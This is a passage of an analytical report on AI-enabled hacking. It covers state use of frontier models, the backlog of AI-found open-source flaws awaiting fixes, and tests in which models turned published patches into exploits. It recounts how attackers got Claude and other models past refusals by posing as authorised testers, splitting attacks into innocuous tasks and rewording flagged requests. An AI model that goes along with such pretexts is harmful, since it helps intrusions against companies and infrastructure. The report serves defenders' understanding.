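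The public evidence shows interest in AI companies' secrets, but it does not show that any state has stolen a copy of a Mythos-class model. Chinese hackers accounted for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, according to figures in The Washington Times (2026) from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. A break-in at a technology company does not necessarily give the attackers access to model weights. Insiders can also steal secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres.

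A successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

### Using closed models under false names

A state can also open an account to use the best public model on the day of release. It needs a false identity, a way around geographic restrictions and a plausible reason for its requests.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

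Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' networks, searched for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators had to approve each escalation, such as exploiting a flaw or taking data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

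Claude also made things up. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It named no victims and could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude, so its estimate of how the work was divided between Claude and the operators is hard for anyone else to check.

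Similar deception has worked for people with far fewer resources. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and who carelessly edited a CV on the computer used for the attacks. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every objection by rewording. According to Uren, this worked because legitimate security work and crime look the same unless one knows what the user intends.

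This route eliminates the lag for publicly sold models. It doesn't give the state access to models withheld by the developer, unless the state can take over an approved customer's account. It also lets an American company see what the state is doing. An intelligence service might accept that exposure for a broad search of targets, but it has good reason to keep its best zero-days and its hidden access to a power grid off another country's servers. For that work, a somewhat weaker model on its own machines may be more useful.

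### Pairing a weaker model with experts

Skilled people can make up for some of what a model lacks by choosing what it examines, discarding false alarms and finishing exploits it has only started. A state with such people therefore does not need to wait for a model that can do the whole job.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, says the best Chinese models are 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones and that his company compensates with security expertise and automated tools, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Zhou said the company's system had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the Chinese government had confirmed, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*.

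Some of Qihoo 360's claims are open to doubt. The company took credit for finding a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. It also says its AI took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that others had missed for about eight years. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers the company's abilities significant but below those of Mythos Preview, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Benincasa thinks the company's system speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not run the whole search on its own.

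Benincasa also thinks Chinese law may matter more than the technical comparison. Companies and researchers in China must report flaws to government agencies before publishing them. A state agency can therefore learn of a zero-day while the software's maker is still working on a fix, even if the finder intended only to help defenders. Defenders may never have had much of a lead in finding flaws over a state with such a law.

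### What states could do before

States were finding and storing zero-days long before AI models could help. Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used four Windows zero-days. The NSA kept another Windows flaw secret for years. Its exploit for that flaw, EternalBlue, leaked in 2017, and other states' hackers built it into their own attacks.

They also had access to infrastructure. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group often got in through zero-days or publicly known flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls and routers. It then used stolen passwords and administrative tools already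 on the victims' computers, which left little malware for scanners to find. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to move from office networks to operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis.

Such activity has continued. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) and its British and Australian counterparts issued guidance on Chinese groups that hide their attacks behind networks of hijacked devices. In August, the FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned of another group.

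A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside with a valid password. If Volt Typhoon entered a water company's network through a firewall flaw in 2021, fixing the firewall in 2026 stops other intruders from using the same flaw. The company still has to search its network for Volt Typhoon and change any passwords the group stole.

### Does AI add more than scale?

One view is that AI lets capable states do more of what they already did. GTG-1002's 2025 campaign fits this view well, since it relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools and Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development. Volt Typhoon reached power and water companies without any known help from a language model.

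But a large enough increase in scale can change an attack's effects. If a person needs two to ten minutes for every one to four hours of the model's work, as in Anthropic's example, one operator could in principle supervise more than twenty such attacks at once. Checking the model's false claims would lower that number. Even so, attackers who would never spend a week of an expert's time on a small utility might spend ten minutes on it. And a country that can send engineers and spare equipment to three damaged utilities may not be able to help three hundred on the same day.

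The 2025 campaign is also a poor guide to what newer models add, because the group used a model that was much worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview. Attacking a pump controller or turbine used to require specialists who could figure out how its unpublished software works. China, Russia and the United States have such specialists. If a model could do that work, a state with few of them would gain an ability it lacked. The argument about scale therefore holds best for the states that were already the most dangerous.

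### Capability and intent

A state with access to a power company's systems has reason to wait before cutting the power, because an attack reveals the intruder and the victim can then remove access that took years to build. That access is most useful at the start of a war or a serious confrontation, when a power cut could delay troops or put pressure on a government. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had taken remarks by Chinese officials at a Geneva meeting the previous December as an indirect admission of the Volt Typhoon intrusions. The Americans understood the intrusions to be a warning about US support for Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility.

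Fear of retaliation also holds states back. A government that cuts off another country's water risks sanctions, attacks on its own infrastructure or a military response. The threat of retaliation deters disruption more than spying, and it deters less once a war has begun. Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, when the two countries were already in conflict.

Zhou, a company founder, compares Mythos Preview to a nuclear weapon and says China needs an equivalent so that each side deters the other. The comparison is imperfect because a country can show that it has a missile and still use it later, whereas revealing a zero-day gives the other side a chance to patch it. Each side may therefore underestimate the other, and each has a reason to use a flaw before someone fixes it.

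Criminals have no territory or power grid of their own to lose, and many live where the police will not arrest them. Some do fear attention. For example, the DarkSide gang announced it was shutting down about a week after its 2021 attack closed the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States. But Uren describes how the criminal service Bumblebee reappeared by October 2024 after an international police operation disrupted it that May, and how another, SystemBC, returned within three months. Such operations delay criminals and cost them money, but do not reliably stop them.

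A water utility may have had no lead over a Chinese intelligence service in April 2026, yet in an ordinary month it may still be more likely to be attacked by criminals than by a state. It needs to install its fixes before criminals get comparable AI tools. To defend against a state, it also has to find any intruder already in its systems, and it has to finish both jobs before the next crisis, which could come before or after any AI release.

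## How quickly are the flaws that AI finds being fixed?

A utility can install a fix only after somebody has written and released one. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software still have no released fix. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and it knew of fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight. Organisations that search their own code have often repaired it much faster. The main cause of the delay seems to be that too few people have time to check and handle the reports.

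### From candidate to released fix

Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts on a dashboard. They cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and include findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. They exclude flaws that Glasswing's members find in their own products.

Each finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Producing candidates takes computing power but little human work, and Claude had produced 37,966 of them by 2 November.

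Six outside security firms do most of the checking. Their staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real flaw and how severe it is, and write a report for the programmers who maintain the software. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

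A confirmed finding may then wait again before it is reported. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this check. Some of the other 4,147 confirmed findings duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says many others are real bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

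After replying to acknowledge the report, the maintainer has to confirm the flaw, find a change that removes it without breaking anything else, test the change and release it. Many maintainers do this unpaid. They may also publish an advisory, which is a public notice of the flaw. Advisories matter to infrastructure because a manufacturer that has built the code into its equipment might not otherwise hear of the fix. Some of those already published cover open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data; DHIS2, a health information system; and Asterisk, which runs telephone systems.

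The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

The baseline is the dashboard's first edition, dated 22 May, which listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The counts for the other stages come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

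| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

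Work piles up at three points. Claude finds possible flaws more than three times as fast as the firms review them, the firms confirm flaws about three times as fast as Anthropic reports them to maintainers, and maintainers receive about seven reports for every fix they release.

### The backlog

In the 164 days between the two dates, reports rose by 3,491 and fixes by 532, so the number of reported flaws without a known fix grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, 3.24 fixes a day, clearing them would take about 3.8 years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

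The pace of fixing has hardly changed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, which works out at three to four a day both before and after that point. Maintainers have been slower to reply, however. They had acknowledged 91% of reports by 22 May but only 71% by 2 November, though some of the later reports were very recent.

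Every report in the May total was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, 967 of the reports still had no known fix.

The 3.8-year figure is a projection from two snapshots, and it is probably too long for serious flaws. Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers often release them without an advisory, and the company then has to search for them with Claude. The outside firms had not checked 63% of the reports, and a false report stays in the unpatched total permanently because there is nothing to patch. Real bugs also stay in the total if a maintainer decides not to fix them, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

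Maintainers also fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 14% of the reports that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, but only 2% of the rest.

How many serious flaws remain depends on who rates them. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings on Anthropic's public list that both had assessed. Maintainers' ratings differ much more from Claude's. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers usually know better which parts of their code an attacker can reach, but they may not know that a pump controller somewhere exposes a function that most of their users never turn on.

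Other gaps in the figures make the backlog look smaller than it is. In November, Anthropic removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its count of reports. The May figure had no such correction, so reports of distinct flaws probably rose by more than 21 a day. The figure of 4,458 also excludes confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, and more than 25,000 candidates that nobody has checked or sent to a maintainer. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that sending the waiting candidates to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace until then. Anthropic has since found candidates faster than it has reported them.

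### Where maintainers' time goes

Maintainers often spend longer checking a report than repairing the flaw. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, writes in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. Early AI reports described functions and crashes that did not exist. Newer ones are mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug threatens security, and they take longer to assess because they are better. The Atlantic Council notes that curl's rate of security reports doubled in a year.

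Maintainers also still receive poor reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects suffered most from low-quality AI contributions. Their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to slow its reports so they could design patches. The company now agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. The rate of 21 reports a day therefore partly reflects how many maintainers can handle. Hiring more people to check candidate flaws would confirm more of them, but would not necessarily lead to more fixes.

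In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which searches the code of projects that apply and sends maintainers the results without Anthropic's usual human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Overloaded projects, where flaws are likely to wait longest, are therefore poor candidates.

The quality of these unchecked reports varies a lot between projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption library is among the most widely used, said the raw reports were as good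 as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

Curl had a worse experience. By early November, the project had assessed 25 of Anthropic's 34 reports, finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones. Curl is unusually well audited, so there may have been little left to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a scanner may also be wrong about what a program is supposed to protect against.

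Work on radare2, a tool for taking apart compiled programs, suggests how much faster fixing could go. In *Myths in R2Land*, its main developer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports in one email and finding no false positives among them. Pancake maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, but an employer allowed two weeks of paid time for the repairs. Using several AI programming agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. One person therefore fixed about 50 a day, while the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard together averaged about three a day.

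The agents' work still required judgement. Anthropic had supplied a proposed patch with each report, but many of the patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, ignored how the program was designed, or left similar bugs nearby. Following up the reports increased the number of findings from 372 to about 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program. Writing the advisories became a large job, and pancake built a separate tool for it.

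About half of AI-generated patches don't work, according to research Keith Hoodlet co-authored and discusses with Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. A maintainer who accepts them without reading them risks leaving a flaw unfixed while telling users it is fixed. In a library used inside medical devices or industrial controllers, a patch that breaks something could also be dangerous, so maintainers of such libraries may not be able to match radare2's pace.

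Whoever finds the flaws can take over some of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This left the maintainers with far less to read, but staff at GitHub or Microsoft had to do the checking.

### Organisations that fix their own code

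Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. According to pancake, this took more than 100 developers about two months. That works out to four or five fixes a day, more than all the projects on the dashboard combined.

Firefox is open source, so publishing the code does not explain the delays elsewhere. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and could search it themselves, so they did not have to rely on an outside firm to write up each flaw or wait for a volunteer to read an email. Mozilla could also set its own timetable and assign enough people to meet it.

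Companies that used Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing their own code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. They used Opus 4.7, which is weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says these fixes came faster than open-source ones largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company can also test a change against its own systems, while the maintainer of a shared library has to avoid breaking thousands of other people's products.

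The comparison somewhat overstates how well the companies are doing. Anthropic did not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, and a company is most likely to run such a tool when it has staff ready to act on the results. The figure is also a total across an unstated number of customers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This total can't be compared directly with the 629 open-source patches, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a program, such as an unsafe setting.

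Glasswing's first members found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic did not say in its May update how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had fixed.

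Even companies that own their code and have plenty of money, such as Microsoft, cannot always fix flaws quickly. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) draws on documents describing hundreds of flaws, many of them critical, that the model had found in more than a dozen Microsoft products. Engineers made a "mad dash" to fix them, but many remained in late July. Some of the products rely on decades-old code. Makers of industrial equipment often have old code too, and far fewer programmers to repair it.

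### Criticism of the figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), an early sceptic, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that Anthropic was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but that almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

In its May update, Anthropic gave three explanations for the lack of known fixes. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, Anthropic was probably missing fixes released without an advisory, and its reports were adding work for people who already had too much. The 90 days had passed by November, so the first explanation no longer accounts for why so many of the May reports lacked a known fix. People outside the company, including Stenberg and maintainers surveyed by the Linux Foundation,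 support the third. Anthropic has also become more open since Schneier wrote. It now publishes details of findings when their disclosure period ends, and anyone can check them against the hashes it published earlier.

The most detailed criticisms come from Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information. Garrity relies mainly on Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed on 2 November, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. Garrity called this "a staggering failure".

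The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, so the two records differ widely on the pace. Part of the difference could be deliberate, because of the 45-day wait after a patch. But that wait should have ended by November for the 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, and the ledger still listed only about half that number, so Garrity is right that the records don't reconcile. The ledger is a poor measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, though. VulnCheck's own search found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the ledger's total of fixes, although a flaw can be catalogued before it has a patch.

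VulnCheck compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidates and gets a rate below 1%. That low rate is a fair criticism of how slowly findings move through Anthropic's process, but most of those candidates have never been reported to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they don't know about. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers.

VulnCheck also doubts that 94.2% of findings can be real when the ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Both can be correct, because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms the bug, even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer does not plan to fix it. But a maintainer who reads "94.2% true positives" might expect nearly every report to lead to a useful fix, and curl's experience shows that this expectation can be badly wrong. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of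 impact.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. Defenders may instead have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's analysis when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published on 11 November.

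### Shorter deadlines

Five days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. The change applies to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes, and that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw before a long deadline runs out.

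Anthropic had not consistently enforced the old deadline. In June, Garrity noticed that ten findings were more than 90 days old and still unpublished. In November, the company acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish those reports.

Anthropic says it will agree on a longer timetable with the vendor when a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner findings that no person has reviewed.

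In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would be within the new limit. But that average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and they tend to fix the easy and urgent ones first. A maintainer who can fix one serious flaw in 30 days may not be able to fix fifty that arrive together. Unless Anthropic grants an extension, it will publish the details of any flaws that remain unpatched.

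## Does publishing a fix help attackers?

A published fix helps attackers against anyone who has not installed it, because the change to the software shows where the flaw was. Using that change to write an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. In tests during 2026, AI models did it in hours or days, for about $1,000 to $2,000 per successful attack. Users often waited a week or more for the same fixes.

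### How a fix gives a flaw away

Suppose a program sets aside room for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. The fix is one new line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that line and guess that long names used to cause trouble. Security researchers call this patch diffing.

Patch diffing is easy with open-source software, because projects publish every change to their code. Makers of closed software such as Windows publish only compiled programs, which consist of instructions for the processor. An attacker has to run the old and new versions through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code without most of the names and comments that help a programmer understand it. An update may also contain hundreds of changes unrelated to security.

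Once attackers have found the change, they have to work out how to reach the faulty code and make the program fail on demand. They must then use that failure to take control of the machine, despite defences against this. Few people could do all this, which gave owners time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks. The paper also mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix in 2017. But WannaCry's makers used the leaked EternalBlue exploit, so they did not have to work backwards from the fix.

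### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how well the company's models could turn fixes into exploits. They started with 18 fixes for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. For each fix, the models received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. They had no access to the internet or to Mozilla's private report on the flaw. The researchers also removed Mozilla's test for the fix, since such a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

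The models first had to show that they had found the right flaw by crashing the old version but not the new one. With three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview managed this for 14 of the 18, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 crashes within 40 minutes. It was also more reliable. When the researchers gave three of the models 50 attempts at every flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, compared with one each for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

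The gap widened when the models had to turn a crash into a working exploit. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and all within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes for the kernel, or core, of Windows. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from compiled files, a decompiled reconstruction, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the unpatched version, for about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 did so with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Mythos Preview again built eight full exploits, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.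 No other model completed one, though Opus 4.8 came close.

Users could not have updated that quickly. For the Firefox flaws, Mozilla released a version of the browser containing the fix a median of 19 days after publishing the code change. Microsoft publishes and releases its fixes on the same day, so the delay for Windows comes afterwards. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think most organisations are slower.

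The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The researchers told the models which code changes were security fixes, whereas an attacker watching Firefox's code would have to pick them out. SpiderMonkey ran without the rest of the browser and its defences. The Windows flaws all required the attacker to already have a limited account on the machine. The researchers also set up Windows to crash as soon as a program misused memory, which made the flaws easier to trigger. They switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. They timed each flaw separately and counted only the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match the totals.

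However, the models had few tools and a limited budget for each attempt, and an attacker could spend more. The test shows that the slowest and most specialised part of the work has become fast and cheap, but an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to take full control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings are based on the assumption that the attacker is human.

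### Epoch AI's test on whole browsers

Epoch AI's experiment in October 2026 was more realistic because the model, GLM-5.3, had to compromise the complete Firefox browser and find the useful fixes itself.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of its release. Epoch told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached that version, and gave it no further help. The goal was to create a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

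GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 at advertised prices.

Ament and colleagues report that Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline environment and running early tests. A newcomer could not have attacked Firefox for $1,000. But an attacker has to pay for the preparation only once, and can then attack each new version for about $1,000 or sell the setup to others. None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

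The published fixes were not enough by themselves to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3 limited control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the visitor's files. The model got past those protections with a separate, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks at least much harder.

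The attack needed another flaw, which shows that layers of defence still work. A published fix may reveal one flaw without giving an attacker control of the whole machine. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of publishing fixes, because part of the attack came from GLM-5.3's own search, which Mozilla could not have prevented by being more secretive.

Epoch's attempts on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. The researchers think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, and they do not take the failure as evidence that Chrome is safer. They point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model that may be better at this work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model had already built working exploits for Chrome in laboratory tests. Epoch's failure does suggest that Chrome was a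 more expensive target than Firefox for this model and setup, but it gives little indication of how long that will last.

An attacker needs only one usable set of flaws per version, and each public fix gives them another chance to find one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of turning any one fix into an exploit, and 20 fixes are public but not yet installed. If the chances are independent, the model has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of exploiting at least one. Defenders are publishing many more fixes than before. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security flaws in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

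Attackers have started to automate the work of turning patches into exploits. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a program that Google found on an attacker's server. The program checked popular web applications for security updates, compared the old and new code, wrote exploits and launched them without human help.

### Who learns about the flaw first?

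Publishing a fix protects the users who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against everyone who hasn't. While the maker holds the fix back, though, every user stays exposed to anyone who has already found the flaw.

Some developers try to compromise by publishing the fix and saying little about it. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in April that he removes unneeded details from the notes on his code changes. Perez (2026) replied in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that this also hides the security fixes from people who need to know about them. Perez works on Debian, a version of Linux whose developers have to pick out such fixes and add them to older software. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) similarly criticizes companies that release security fixes silently, because users then find it harder to tell which updates are urgent.

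Describing security fixes vaguely made more sense when attackers had to pay an expert to find them among thousands of routine changes. GLM-5.3 picked out Mozilla's disguised fixes without being told which they were. A water utility is unlikely to have anyone looking for such fixes in the software its equipment runs, so a vague note may now be more likely to keep the utility from noticing a fix than to keep an attacker from finding it.

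Even projects that intend to be open about flaws often warn users late. In a set of publicly catalogued flaws, *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that developers had fixed 97.1% before disclosing them. Disclosure came a median of 18 days after the fix, and some very long delays raised the mean to 147 days. During that time, an attacker who reads code changes can learn about a flaw before an owner who waits for the announcement.

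The flood of AI-discovered flaws is delaying some warnings further. Security tools identify a flaw by its CVE number, which comes from an international catalogue. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) reports that the developer of rclone, a program for copying files, says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign these numbers, up from two or three days. The project therefore releases its fixes before the flaws have numbers.

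### Can developers still keep a secret?

Coordinated disclosure, with its 90-day limit, assumes, among other things, that the person who reported the flaw is probably the only one who has found it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this assumption is no longer true.

Published fixes have also exposed flaws that were meant to stay secret. In spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag to the kernel's security team. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) recounts that another researcher then saw the fix in Linux's public code and publicly explained what it meant. The flaw became public just over a week after Kim's report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. Many users get Linux through companies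 that need time to prepare their own updates, and those companies lost most of that time.

In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that an attacker might not need to see a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Madhavapeddy had shared a proposed fix for discussion, and about ten minutes later a website began receiving automated requests that tested for that kind of flaw. Such requests are common on the internet, so the timing does not prove that somebody had read the fix. Madhavapeddy then asked AI agents to look for the flaw, giving them only a rough idea of what it was about. Claude Fable refused, but agents using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found it. Madhavapeddy wrote that "just the rumour" of a flaw now seems to be enough, in a post quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

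Madhavapeddy knows OCaml unusually well, so someone less expert might have given the agents a worse hint. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October, a company that had heard only that something was coming in PHP found the flaw that night.

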